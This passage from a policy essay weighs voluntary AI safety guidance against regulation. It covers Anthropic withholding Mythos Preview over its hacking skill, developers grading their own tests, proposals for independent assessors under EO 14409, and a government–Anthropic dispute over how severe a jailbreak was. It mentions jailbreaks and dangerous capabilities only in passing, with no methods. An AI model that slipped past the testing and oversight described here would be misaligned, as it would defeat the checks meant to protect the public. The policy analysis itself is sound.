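Critics object that the guidance is voluntary, that developers grade themselves and that they choose which results to publish. The Anthropic case illustrates each objection. No rule required the company to withhold Mythos Preview. It designed many of the tests, interpreted the results and made the release decision itself. In its launch post for Fable 5, it reported that the model complied with no harmful requests in one test, but it did not say how many requests the testers had tried. Some of the employees in Mills's report fear that executives will put profits ahead of safety, and voluntary guidance gives those employees no power to stop a release.

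Self-grading can remain a problem even when government runs the tests. The Federation of American Scientists objects that under EO 14409 the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside reviewer to catch mistakes. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint independent assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which can work with classified material and don't depend on developers' money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation concedes that adding an assessor would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts, staff and secure facilities.

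It also proposes that NIST, in consultation with the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Companies could then see why they had or hadn't received early access to a model. Both proposals would make the June order fairer and more credible, but testing would still be voluntary and the public still couldn't examine a classified benchmark.

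Defenders of voluntary guidance value its adaptability. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking skill, even though the company's written policy didn't require it to, and a law with fixed thresholds might not have covered the same danger. The OCC likewise expects to update its framework regularly as the technology changes. Defenders also value a shared vocabulary. Lane cites NIST's hope that common terms and methods will let organisations measure their systems in comparable ways and help those with fewer resources innovate with confidence.

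In the June dispute, the government and Anthropic had no common scale for the severity of a jailbreak, which supports the argument for a shared vocabulary. The dispute also shows that the existing vocabulary was still incomplete more than three years after NIST published the AI RMF.

A legislature could require testing and disclosure, with an outside check, and still keep guidance adaptable by leaving the limits to developers and the methods to NIST. Anthropic wants the rules for testing and safeguards written into "strong regulation" that applies equally to all developers of the most advanced models.
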